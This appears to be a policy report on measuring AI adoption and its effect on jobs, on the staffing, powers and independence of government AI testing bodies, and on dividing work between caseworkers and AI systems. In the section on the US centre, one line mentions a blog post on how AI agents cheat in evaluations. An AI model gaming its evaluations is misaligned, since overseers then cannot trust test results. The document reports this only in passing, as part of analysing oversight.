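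Authorities could reduce this problem by asking every company how it found an incident and how many records it had searched. Anthropic's July disclosure came close to providing this information, reporting three incidents in more than 141,000 records. For systems in public use, authorities would also need to know how much people use them.

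## Statistics on AI use and its effects

Statistical offices are well placed to find out how many businesses and people use AI, because they already keep lists of the country's employers and regularly survey them. Measuring how AI affects jobs is much harder.

### How the US Census Bureau measures AI use

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that it draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year, taking the same percentage from each industry in each state. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks.

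Frequent surveys suit a technology that spreads quickly, but consecutive surveys question different panels of businesses, so a single result can mislead. According to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of businesses using AI fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February 2026, then rose to 18.2% two weeks later. It is unlikely that one in fourteen of the businesses using AI stopped for two weeks, so the dip probably reflects the change of panel. Averaging six consecutive surveys gives a steadier figure because it includes every panel once.

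Businesses do not have to answer, and some kinds answer less often than others, so the bureau weights the replies. If it contacts 1,000 businesses of one kind and 50 reply, each reply counts for 20. It adjusts first by state and business size, then by industry and size.

Weights cannot correct the results if businesses interested in AI are more likely to reply than similar businesses that are not. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for that period, or about 117,000 businesses. In a 2023 filing, the bureau had expected a response rate of at least 30% for the survey.

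About 18% of the businesses that replied reported using AI. With so many replies, the margin of error from chance alone is only about 0.2 percentage points, before allowing for the weights. Missing replies could change the estimate far more. The true share would be about 24% if 25% of the businesses that did not reply used AI, and about 11% if only 10% of them did.

The result also depends on whether the bureau counts businesses or jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. The 32% is not the share of workers who use AI, because all 10,000 employees of a bank are included even if only its marketing department uses AI.

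### Two changes of wording

The survey originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. A federal government shutdown then stopped the survey from 6 October to 16 November 2025. When the survey resumed, the bureau asked about AI use "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes.

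A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered "no" in September and "yes" in November. A graph that joined the two series would therefore show a rise of about 7 percentage points in two months, mostly because the new question was broader. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses in areas such as marketing, administration and finance, which the old question did not capture. Under the broader question, the share of firms using AI took almost eleven months to rise by another 7 points, from 17.3% to 24.6% in early October 2026.

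When a statistical office changes a question, it can measure the effect by asking each half of the same panel a different version. Without such a test, leaving a visible gap in the graph is better than rescaling the old figures. Multiplying them by about 1.7 would bring them up to the new level, but this assumes that the ratio between the narrow and broad measures was always the same, which nobody can check because the two published series do not overlap.

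The old question may also have given the wrong impression of the trend. After the bureau released results on 20 November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited a sharp fall in AI use at the largest businesses as a sign of weak demand. Willison's (2026) *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* reports that, on the broader question, use among businesses with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

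The question's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives different examples. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the next survey, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this. Excluding "do not know" answers, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether measured AI use rose or fell depends on whether those answers are counted.

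### Other surveys and companies' own data

Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because their respondents differ. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) cover individuals.

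| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US employers | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| The Tribune, August 2026 | 2,473 alumni of the Goldman Sachs programme | The business uses AI | 86% |
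| Federal Reserve, November 2025 | US workers | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Employed US adults | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |

These figures can all be right. The Goldman Sachs alumni chose to join a business programme and may be keener on new tools than most owners. Workers may also use AI when their employer has not adopted it. In the Census supplement, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. The Census survey is probably the best guide to how many American employers use AI, despite its low response rate, because it samples from a register of nearly all of them. A survey of workers better estimates how many people use AI in their jobs.

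AI companies can observe how people use their products without relying on users' memories. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts requests to Claude by the work tasks they relate to, and by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. It doesn't cover use of rival products or people who use no AI. Claude classifies the requests, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the results. There is also a break in the series, because the March 2025 release covered only the consumer application, while later releases also cover requests that other companies' software sends to the model.

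Payment records are another source of data on business AI use. Ramp, a financial technology company, has its own measure, which put AI use among American firms at 40% in early 2025, according to Mint. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticised the old Census question for missing back-office work. Payment records show that a business bought an AI product, but they miss free tools and businesses that use another payment provider. Companies' data are therefore most useful for detail about their own customers. Outsiders can judge the Census Bureau's figures more easily because it publishes its questions, weighting method and response rates.

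### Why effects are harder to measure than use

Businesses can report whether they used AI last week, but nobody can directly observe AI's effect on jobs, because that requires knowing what would have happened without AI. In the 2025–26 Census supplement, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. This is good evidence against mass layoffs, but the survey could miss reduced hiring. A manager who hires two graduates instead of the usual three may not think of AI as the reason, and the survey does not question people who were not hired.

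*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to track employment at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five bands by how far language models could do their tasks, and compares employment in each band before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

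Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two bands most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed bands was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Total employment in the sample grew.

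Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this, and their own checks give reasons for caution. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed bands fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, but then kept falling behind for more than three years, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

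*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) suggests a different explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires, which is that remote work makes junior staff harder to train and supervise. The study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025, and measured the share of new hires who were junior. In separate models, high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share by 2025 (for a difference of two standard deviations). When both were in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

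The effect of remote work can look like an effect of AI because the same office jobs tend to rank high on measures of both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Suppose remote work reduced the junior share by 5 points and AI had no effect. If the ordinary correlation were also 0.77, a study that looked only at AI exposure would still find a fall of 5 × 0.77, or about 3.9 points.

The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring is also consistent with remote work as a cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a separate paper by the economist Joshua Mask, which found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations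 exposed to AI.

Researchers can help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work by studying jobs that are fairly exposed to AI but cannot easily be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that are hard to do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement between the two studies therefore seems to come largely from their data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements and judge seniority partly by the role.

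The evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in these occupations is fairly strong, but the evidence on how much of the weakening AI caused is weak. A minister who quoted the 19% as jobs lost to AI would be overstating the evidence. Both studies' main comparisons use estimates of what AI could do in an occupation, not records of which employers had adopted it. The firms in the ADP data are anonymous, so researchers cannot match them to data on AI use.

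A statistical office that asks employers about AI could link their answers to employment records over several years. This would be a large improvement but not a complete solution, because firms that adopt AI differ from firms that do not. In the Census data, for instance, firms that use AI more widely tend to perform better commercially.

### Inputs to AI, and AI inside government

Governments can also track what goes into AI, including computing power, electricity, money and skilled staff. These figures can show growth early, but they are poor substitutes for figures on use. A data centre's electricity meter does not separate AI from other computing, and a new chip may do more work with less power. Spending can also grow far faster than demand. Mint cites an estimate from the bank JPMorgan Chase that planned investment in AI infrastructure would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue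 to pay off, compared with about $50 billion at the time. Job advertisements are a quick way to measure demand for AI skills, but AI tools can lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

Stanford's AI Index is a convenient starting point because it gathers many such measures in one place. It relies heavily on data that others collect, so users still need to check the original source. Its measures of capability are also weak evidence of how widely AI is used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its finding that AI scores on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the old Census question, rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to only 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group.

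The Census survey excludes public administration, so it would not cover an American version of the invented benefits office. Public inventories partly fill this gap. A December 2020 executive order required most US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and the 2024 inventories contained more than 1,700 entries. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, and other agencies may leave out sensitive uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that most of the inventories it reviewed were incomplete or inaccurate.

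The number of entries in a government AI inventory does not show how widely the systems are used. A trial with three users is one entry, and so is a system that recommends decisions on 10,000 benefit claims a month. Inventories would be more useful if agencies also had to state how many decisions each system affects and how often staff override it.

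## Staff, money, legal powers and independence

Tests, incident reports and surveys depend on agencies that can hire specialists, get access to AI systems and publish what they find. Three public bodies do much of this work on the most capable models: the American centre CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), UK AISI and the European Commission's AI Office.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
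|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Mandate | Unclassified tests of AI capabilities and security risks; voluntary guidance | Research and tests on serious risks from AI | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
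| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to publish its tests | None | None | None |
| Answers to | NIST and the Commerce Secretary; informally, the White House | The science and technology ministry | The Commission |

The British budget is an estimate from two comparisons with the American one, which roughly agree. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November 2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would make the British figure about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, because it includes half of the loan, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that. The staff figures for UK AISI and the AI Office come from their own websites and are hard to compare, because the AI Office's total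 includes lawyers and administrators.

Each of the three belongs to a larger department whose political leaders can change its priorities, so none is independent in the way that a court or a central bank is. The American centre is the most exposed to such changes because no law sets out its responsibilities.

### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and other partners on ways to assess risk. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. An order from Biden had required developers to share safety data on advanced systems with the government, but President Trump repealed it within hours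 of taking office in January 2025, and the institute then had to rely on companies' consent.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role was largely unchanged, since it would still test models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a larger change, from an institute with a mission to work with academics and civil society to a centre meant to be industry's main point of contact and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Both readings are plausible, because the centre kept its activities but its stated purpose changed.

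Its leadership became unstable in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

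In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security. The agreements may still be in effect.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI.

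### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The agencies assess the model with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

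Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that earlier drafts reportedly set a 90-day period for this access and that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Partners get early use of a powerful model, so companies left out may want to know why they weren't chosen.

The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only to require the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult it through the Commerce Department. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

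The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. But a developer may not feel free to refuse, because the government can restrict or delay models in other ways. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which senior White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders argued over. More staff and better tests would not have given the evaluations more influence, because nobody had to take CAISI's findings into account.

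### When model assessments stopped

Accounts of when CAISI stopped publishing model assessments differ because the instruction to stop came weeks before publication ended. In the week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to halt publication while agencies carried out the order. Transformer also dates the halt to June. CAISI continued to test models internally.

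Yet two assessments came out in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI completed its work on that Chinese model on 8 July. CAISI's full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers safeguards as well as capabilities. On 23 July, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the British institute. In August, according to AP, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

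The instruction therefore dates from early June, but publication ended only after 23 July. Both July assessments covered Chinese models, so officials may have exempted foreign models or approved these two reports individually. The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, and their 60-day deadline for designing the testing process passed on 1 August. AP found that the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

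Some of the centre's research continued, however. In October it published its practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which NIST listed among its news. It also still had a research blog, with a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Outsiders could still get its general advice, but no new results for particular models.

### Secrecy and publication

Governments have a reasonable national-security case for keeping some results secret. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's cyber skills to learn which model to use and which attacks it carries out well. A classified benchmark can include unfixed software weaknesses, which would make the test more realistic but dangerous to publish. Developers may also show an agency more if they trust it to keep their secrets, and the June order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection.

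These arguments apply to test items and working attacks, but they are much weaker for a general account of what an agency tested and how the model performed. UK AISI, for instance, publishes scores and success rates from its cyber ranges without giving readers a usable attack. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so most of its findings should be easier to release than the NSA's.

Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Other researchers could check CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro for errors, for example, but a flawed test that is kept inside government might go unchallenged for months. A hospital or benefits office also cannot use a classified score to choose a product.

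Critics who spoke to AP worried that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to tell if nobody outside government can read the findings.

A workable rule would require the agency to publish the name of each model it tests, an outline of the method and the main result by a fixed date. The agency could withhold dangerous details after giving its reasons in writing to an inspector or a congressional committee. The date should leave the developer enough time to fix serious weaknesses, but the developer should not be able to veto publication.

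### Control by the White House

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The same month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job.

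AP then reported in November that the White House arrangement had begun informally. Two anonymous former officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. This account is consistent with the earlier one, but both rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows that anyone has changed a test result.

Closer ties could help the centre. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. The episode with Anthropic's models supports this, because good tests are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. Some people AP spoke to also thought the move might bring more money.

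UK AISI shows that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety documents for recent models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. This is only partial evidence of which institute does better work, because the companies decide what to include and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately.

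The American arrangement is riskier because it is informal. If the centre's staff officially report to the Commerce Department but in practice answer to the White House, Congress may not know whom to question. Congress already struggles to get answers. In a letter quoted in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department, not just the centre, and she belongs to the opposition party.

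House bill H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, partly because specialists can earn much more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress had given the centre $10 million in each of the previous three financial years, while the models it tested became far more capable.

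A law would make it harder to abolish the centre or quietly change its work, and might make it easier to recruit staff. It would not by itself require companies to hand over models or officials to take the centre's findings into account. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. But the Energy Department has its own programmes to promote, so it might have a conflict of interest too.

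### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on the European Commission's behalf, and does not need a developer's consent to do so. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The Commission can start with an informal dialogue, then formally request documents and other information. If the information is not enough to judge whether a developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including source code. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the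 evaluation.

The Commission can then require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Refusing access can lead to the same maximum fine as failing to report a serious incident. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the Commission has used these powers. It does not have to announce its requests for information, and the Act protects the trade secrets it obtains. A recall or fine would normally come late in the process, so seeing none after three months would reveal little. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. A yearly count of information requests, evaluations and refusals would let the European Parliament judge whether the AI Office was active, without exposing any company's secrets.

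The Commission's powers apply to models on the EU market, so they give it little authority over a system that a company uses only inside its American offices. Legal access is also of little use without engineers who can test the model. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it would compete for them with UK AISI, CAISSI and the companies.

### Evaluators from outside government

Governments can add capacity by using private evaluators. How much the public can trust the results depends on who pays the evaluators, who chooses them and who sees what they find.

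**Embedded evaluators** work inside a company for months, where they can examine unreleased models and watch how staff respond to warning signs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose the evaluators, negotiate what they may publish, and end the arrangement. It is also a problem if the evaluators come to depend on the company for their income.

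American bank supervision offers a stronger version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, stations examiners at the largest banks. Its funding comes mainly from fees that banks must pay, but it chooses the examiners and receives their findings. An AI agency could do the same, though it would need a law to compel access and would have to rotate examiners so that they did not become too friendly with the companies they examine.

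**Licensed auditors** would be private firms approved by a government. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, CAISI would separate from NIST and would license and oversee these firms. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. California's approach also focuses on who may audit, through licensing or registration. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to be honest. It does much less to make auditors independent if developers still choose among the licensed firms and pay them, because an auditor known for being strict may lose customers.

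Illinois's approach is to make audits mandatory, but a mandatory audit can become a formality if the law does not say what the auditor must examine. The developer would normally choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts, so the law also needs to settle whether a regulator gets the full report and how much of it the public can read.

**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits companies to less. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no legal force, so each company can largely decide whom to hire and what to disclose, and presumably pays the auditor. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A board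 committee may still be useful, because a worried auditor can report to people senior to the managers responsible for a product.

The most developed answer to the problem of companies choosing their own examiners comes from Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would pay, but they would no longer pick. (The June order's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" is a different body, which coordinates the repair of software weaknesses.)

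There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of design can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. False reports that a plant met the pollution limit fell by 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

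The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning the auditors achieved on its own. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model. An AI clearinghouse should therefore pay for repeat tests as well as assign the auditors.

Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse, which would accredit and assign auditors, would also be federal, so a president who could pressure CAISSI might also pressure the clearinghouse. The fee is also opt-in, so a company that dislikes scrutiny could decline to join. Requiring the largest developers to join would solve that, and a rule on publishing results would leave less room for political pressure.

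Private auditors help most where government has too few staff, but government still needs enough experts of its own to recognize a poor audit. The draft federal bill would have required CAISI to license and supervise audit firms, although its staff were already stretched by testing models.

### The international network

Institutes can also share the work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no power over companies and depends on what each government is willing to share.

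Several institutes now examine the same family of models. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that Japan's institute published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. CAISI had assessed an earlier model in the series, GLM-5.2, in July. When one institute stops publishing, others can partly fill the gap for models with published weights, but they can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer gives them access.

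Critics say these bodies concentrate on new models and security threats and neglect the systems that already affect people. Oduro saw this in the American institute from the start. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, and she asked that all the groups address concerns such as discrimination. NIST instead turned the proposed group into one on safety and security. The current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to focus on and does not mention discrimination.

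The neglect is partial, since the American centre also produced the study of monitoring after release that NIST published in March 2026. A centre with $10 million a year also has to set priorities. Few other public bodies can test whether a model helps someone attack a power grid, while sector regulators in a rich country may be able to check the AI systems that hospitals and lenders use.

Many poorer countries do not have such regulators. Kenya was the only founding member of the network from outside the rich world. A poorer country may import a system whose developer, host and testers are all abroad, and have little leverage over any of them. Tests in English may also not show how well the system handles local languages or paperwork. The network has begun to address language through a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. But the exercise did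 not examine how organisations use the models, so it could not show, for example, whether a lender in Nairobi was wrongly turning people down. That would require local staff with access to the lender's records and the authority to reopen its decisions.

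## Dividing work between people and machines

To find out whether a person really supervises an AI system, a government first has to know which parts of the work each does. A rule that "a caseworker makes the decision" is too vague, because that caseworker may have read the whole file or only a one-line recommendation. Researchers have developed several methods for describing and designing this division of work, most of them before AI agents could work alone for hours.

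### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways to split a decision between a person and a computer. The usual version of the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
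6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A system might do all of the reading and none of the deciding, so a single number can't fully describe how automated it is. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own degree of automation. They judge a design mainly by how it affects the person's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it leads to complacency or loss of skill. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action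 could do.

The invented benefits office can be rated on this grid, but only roughly for the first two stages, because the ten levels describe decisions and actions.

| Stage | AI system | Caseworker | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads the form and documents | Can open the originals | High |
| Analysing | Compares the facts with the rules | Can check the reasoning | High |
| Deciding | Recommends approval or refusal | Accepts or overrides the recommendation | Level 4 |
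| Acting | Issues the decision after confirmation | Presses "confirm" | Level 5 |

If the office moves the last stage up to level 6 to clear a backlog, each recommendation takes effect after two working days unless a caseworker vetoes it. A file that nobody has reached, which would have waited in the queue at level 5, now goes out as a decision. The caseworker no longer decides every claim and instead has to pick out the files most likely to contain a mistake within those two days.

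Suppose also that the system recommends the wrong decision for 8% of claims, and that caseworkers who read the files correct half of these errors and add none of their own. If they can read only 8,000 of the month's 10,000 files, level 5 leaves 2,000 claimants waiting. Level 6 leaves nobody waiting, but if the unread files are typical, the share of wrong decisions rises from 4% to 4.8%. The office would have to re-decide about 3,900 claims, sampled as in its monthly checks, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

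A change at an earlier stage can matter just as much. If the software showed caseworkers only a summary instead of the documents, they would still confirm every claim, and the office would still comply with a rule that a person must decide. But the caseworkers could no longer notice when the system had misread a payslip. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.

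The ten levels are easy to misuse because, as a single scale, they suggest that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken them more seriously than he expected. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the 2022 report on human-AI teaming, calls it inaccurate to read the levels as a conflict between human and AI control. The MAGIC CARPET landing system is a counterexample, because the pilot arguably has better control of the flight path when it is switched on.

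Tsamados (2024) treats supervision and teaming as two approaches to controlling an AI system in use. The ten levels of automation suit supervision because they describe how much the person has handed over to the machine. They do not cover what the person and the machine need to know about each other, and that knowledge matters most when both work on the same task.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for such shared tasks. It has designers work out three requirements for each task:

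- **Observability:** what each party must be able to see of the other's state, and of what the other knows about the task
- **Predictability:** what each must be able to expect the other to do
- **Directability:** how each must be able to influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning

The aim is to have enough of each, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

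The requirements come from an interdependence table. A designer lists the tasks and the capacities each one requires, such as a skill or a piece of knowledge, then rates how well each party could perform the task and how much the other could help. Some help is essential, as when a robot cannot open a door, while other help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. Johnson and colleagues believe that handling optional help well often separates great teams from good ones, though they base this on their own observations rather than measurement.

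One row of the table concerns a robot crossing rough ground. The robot can avoid obstacles and can judge whether one is passable, though not always reliably, and a remote operator could help it judge more reliably. If the designer decides to support that help, the three requirements apply. The same reasoning works for the benefits office.

| | Robot | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | Judge whether an obstacle is passable | Judge what income a scanned payslip shows |
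| Performer | The robot, not fully reliable | The AI system, not fully reliable |
| Helper | The remote operator | The caseworker |
| Observability | The operator can see the obstacle | The caseworker sees the scan beside the figure taken from it |
| Predictability | The robot asks for help before it proceeds | The system flags every payslip it could not read clearly |
| Directability | The answer changes what the robot does | A corrected figure changes the recommendation |

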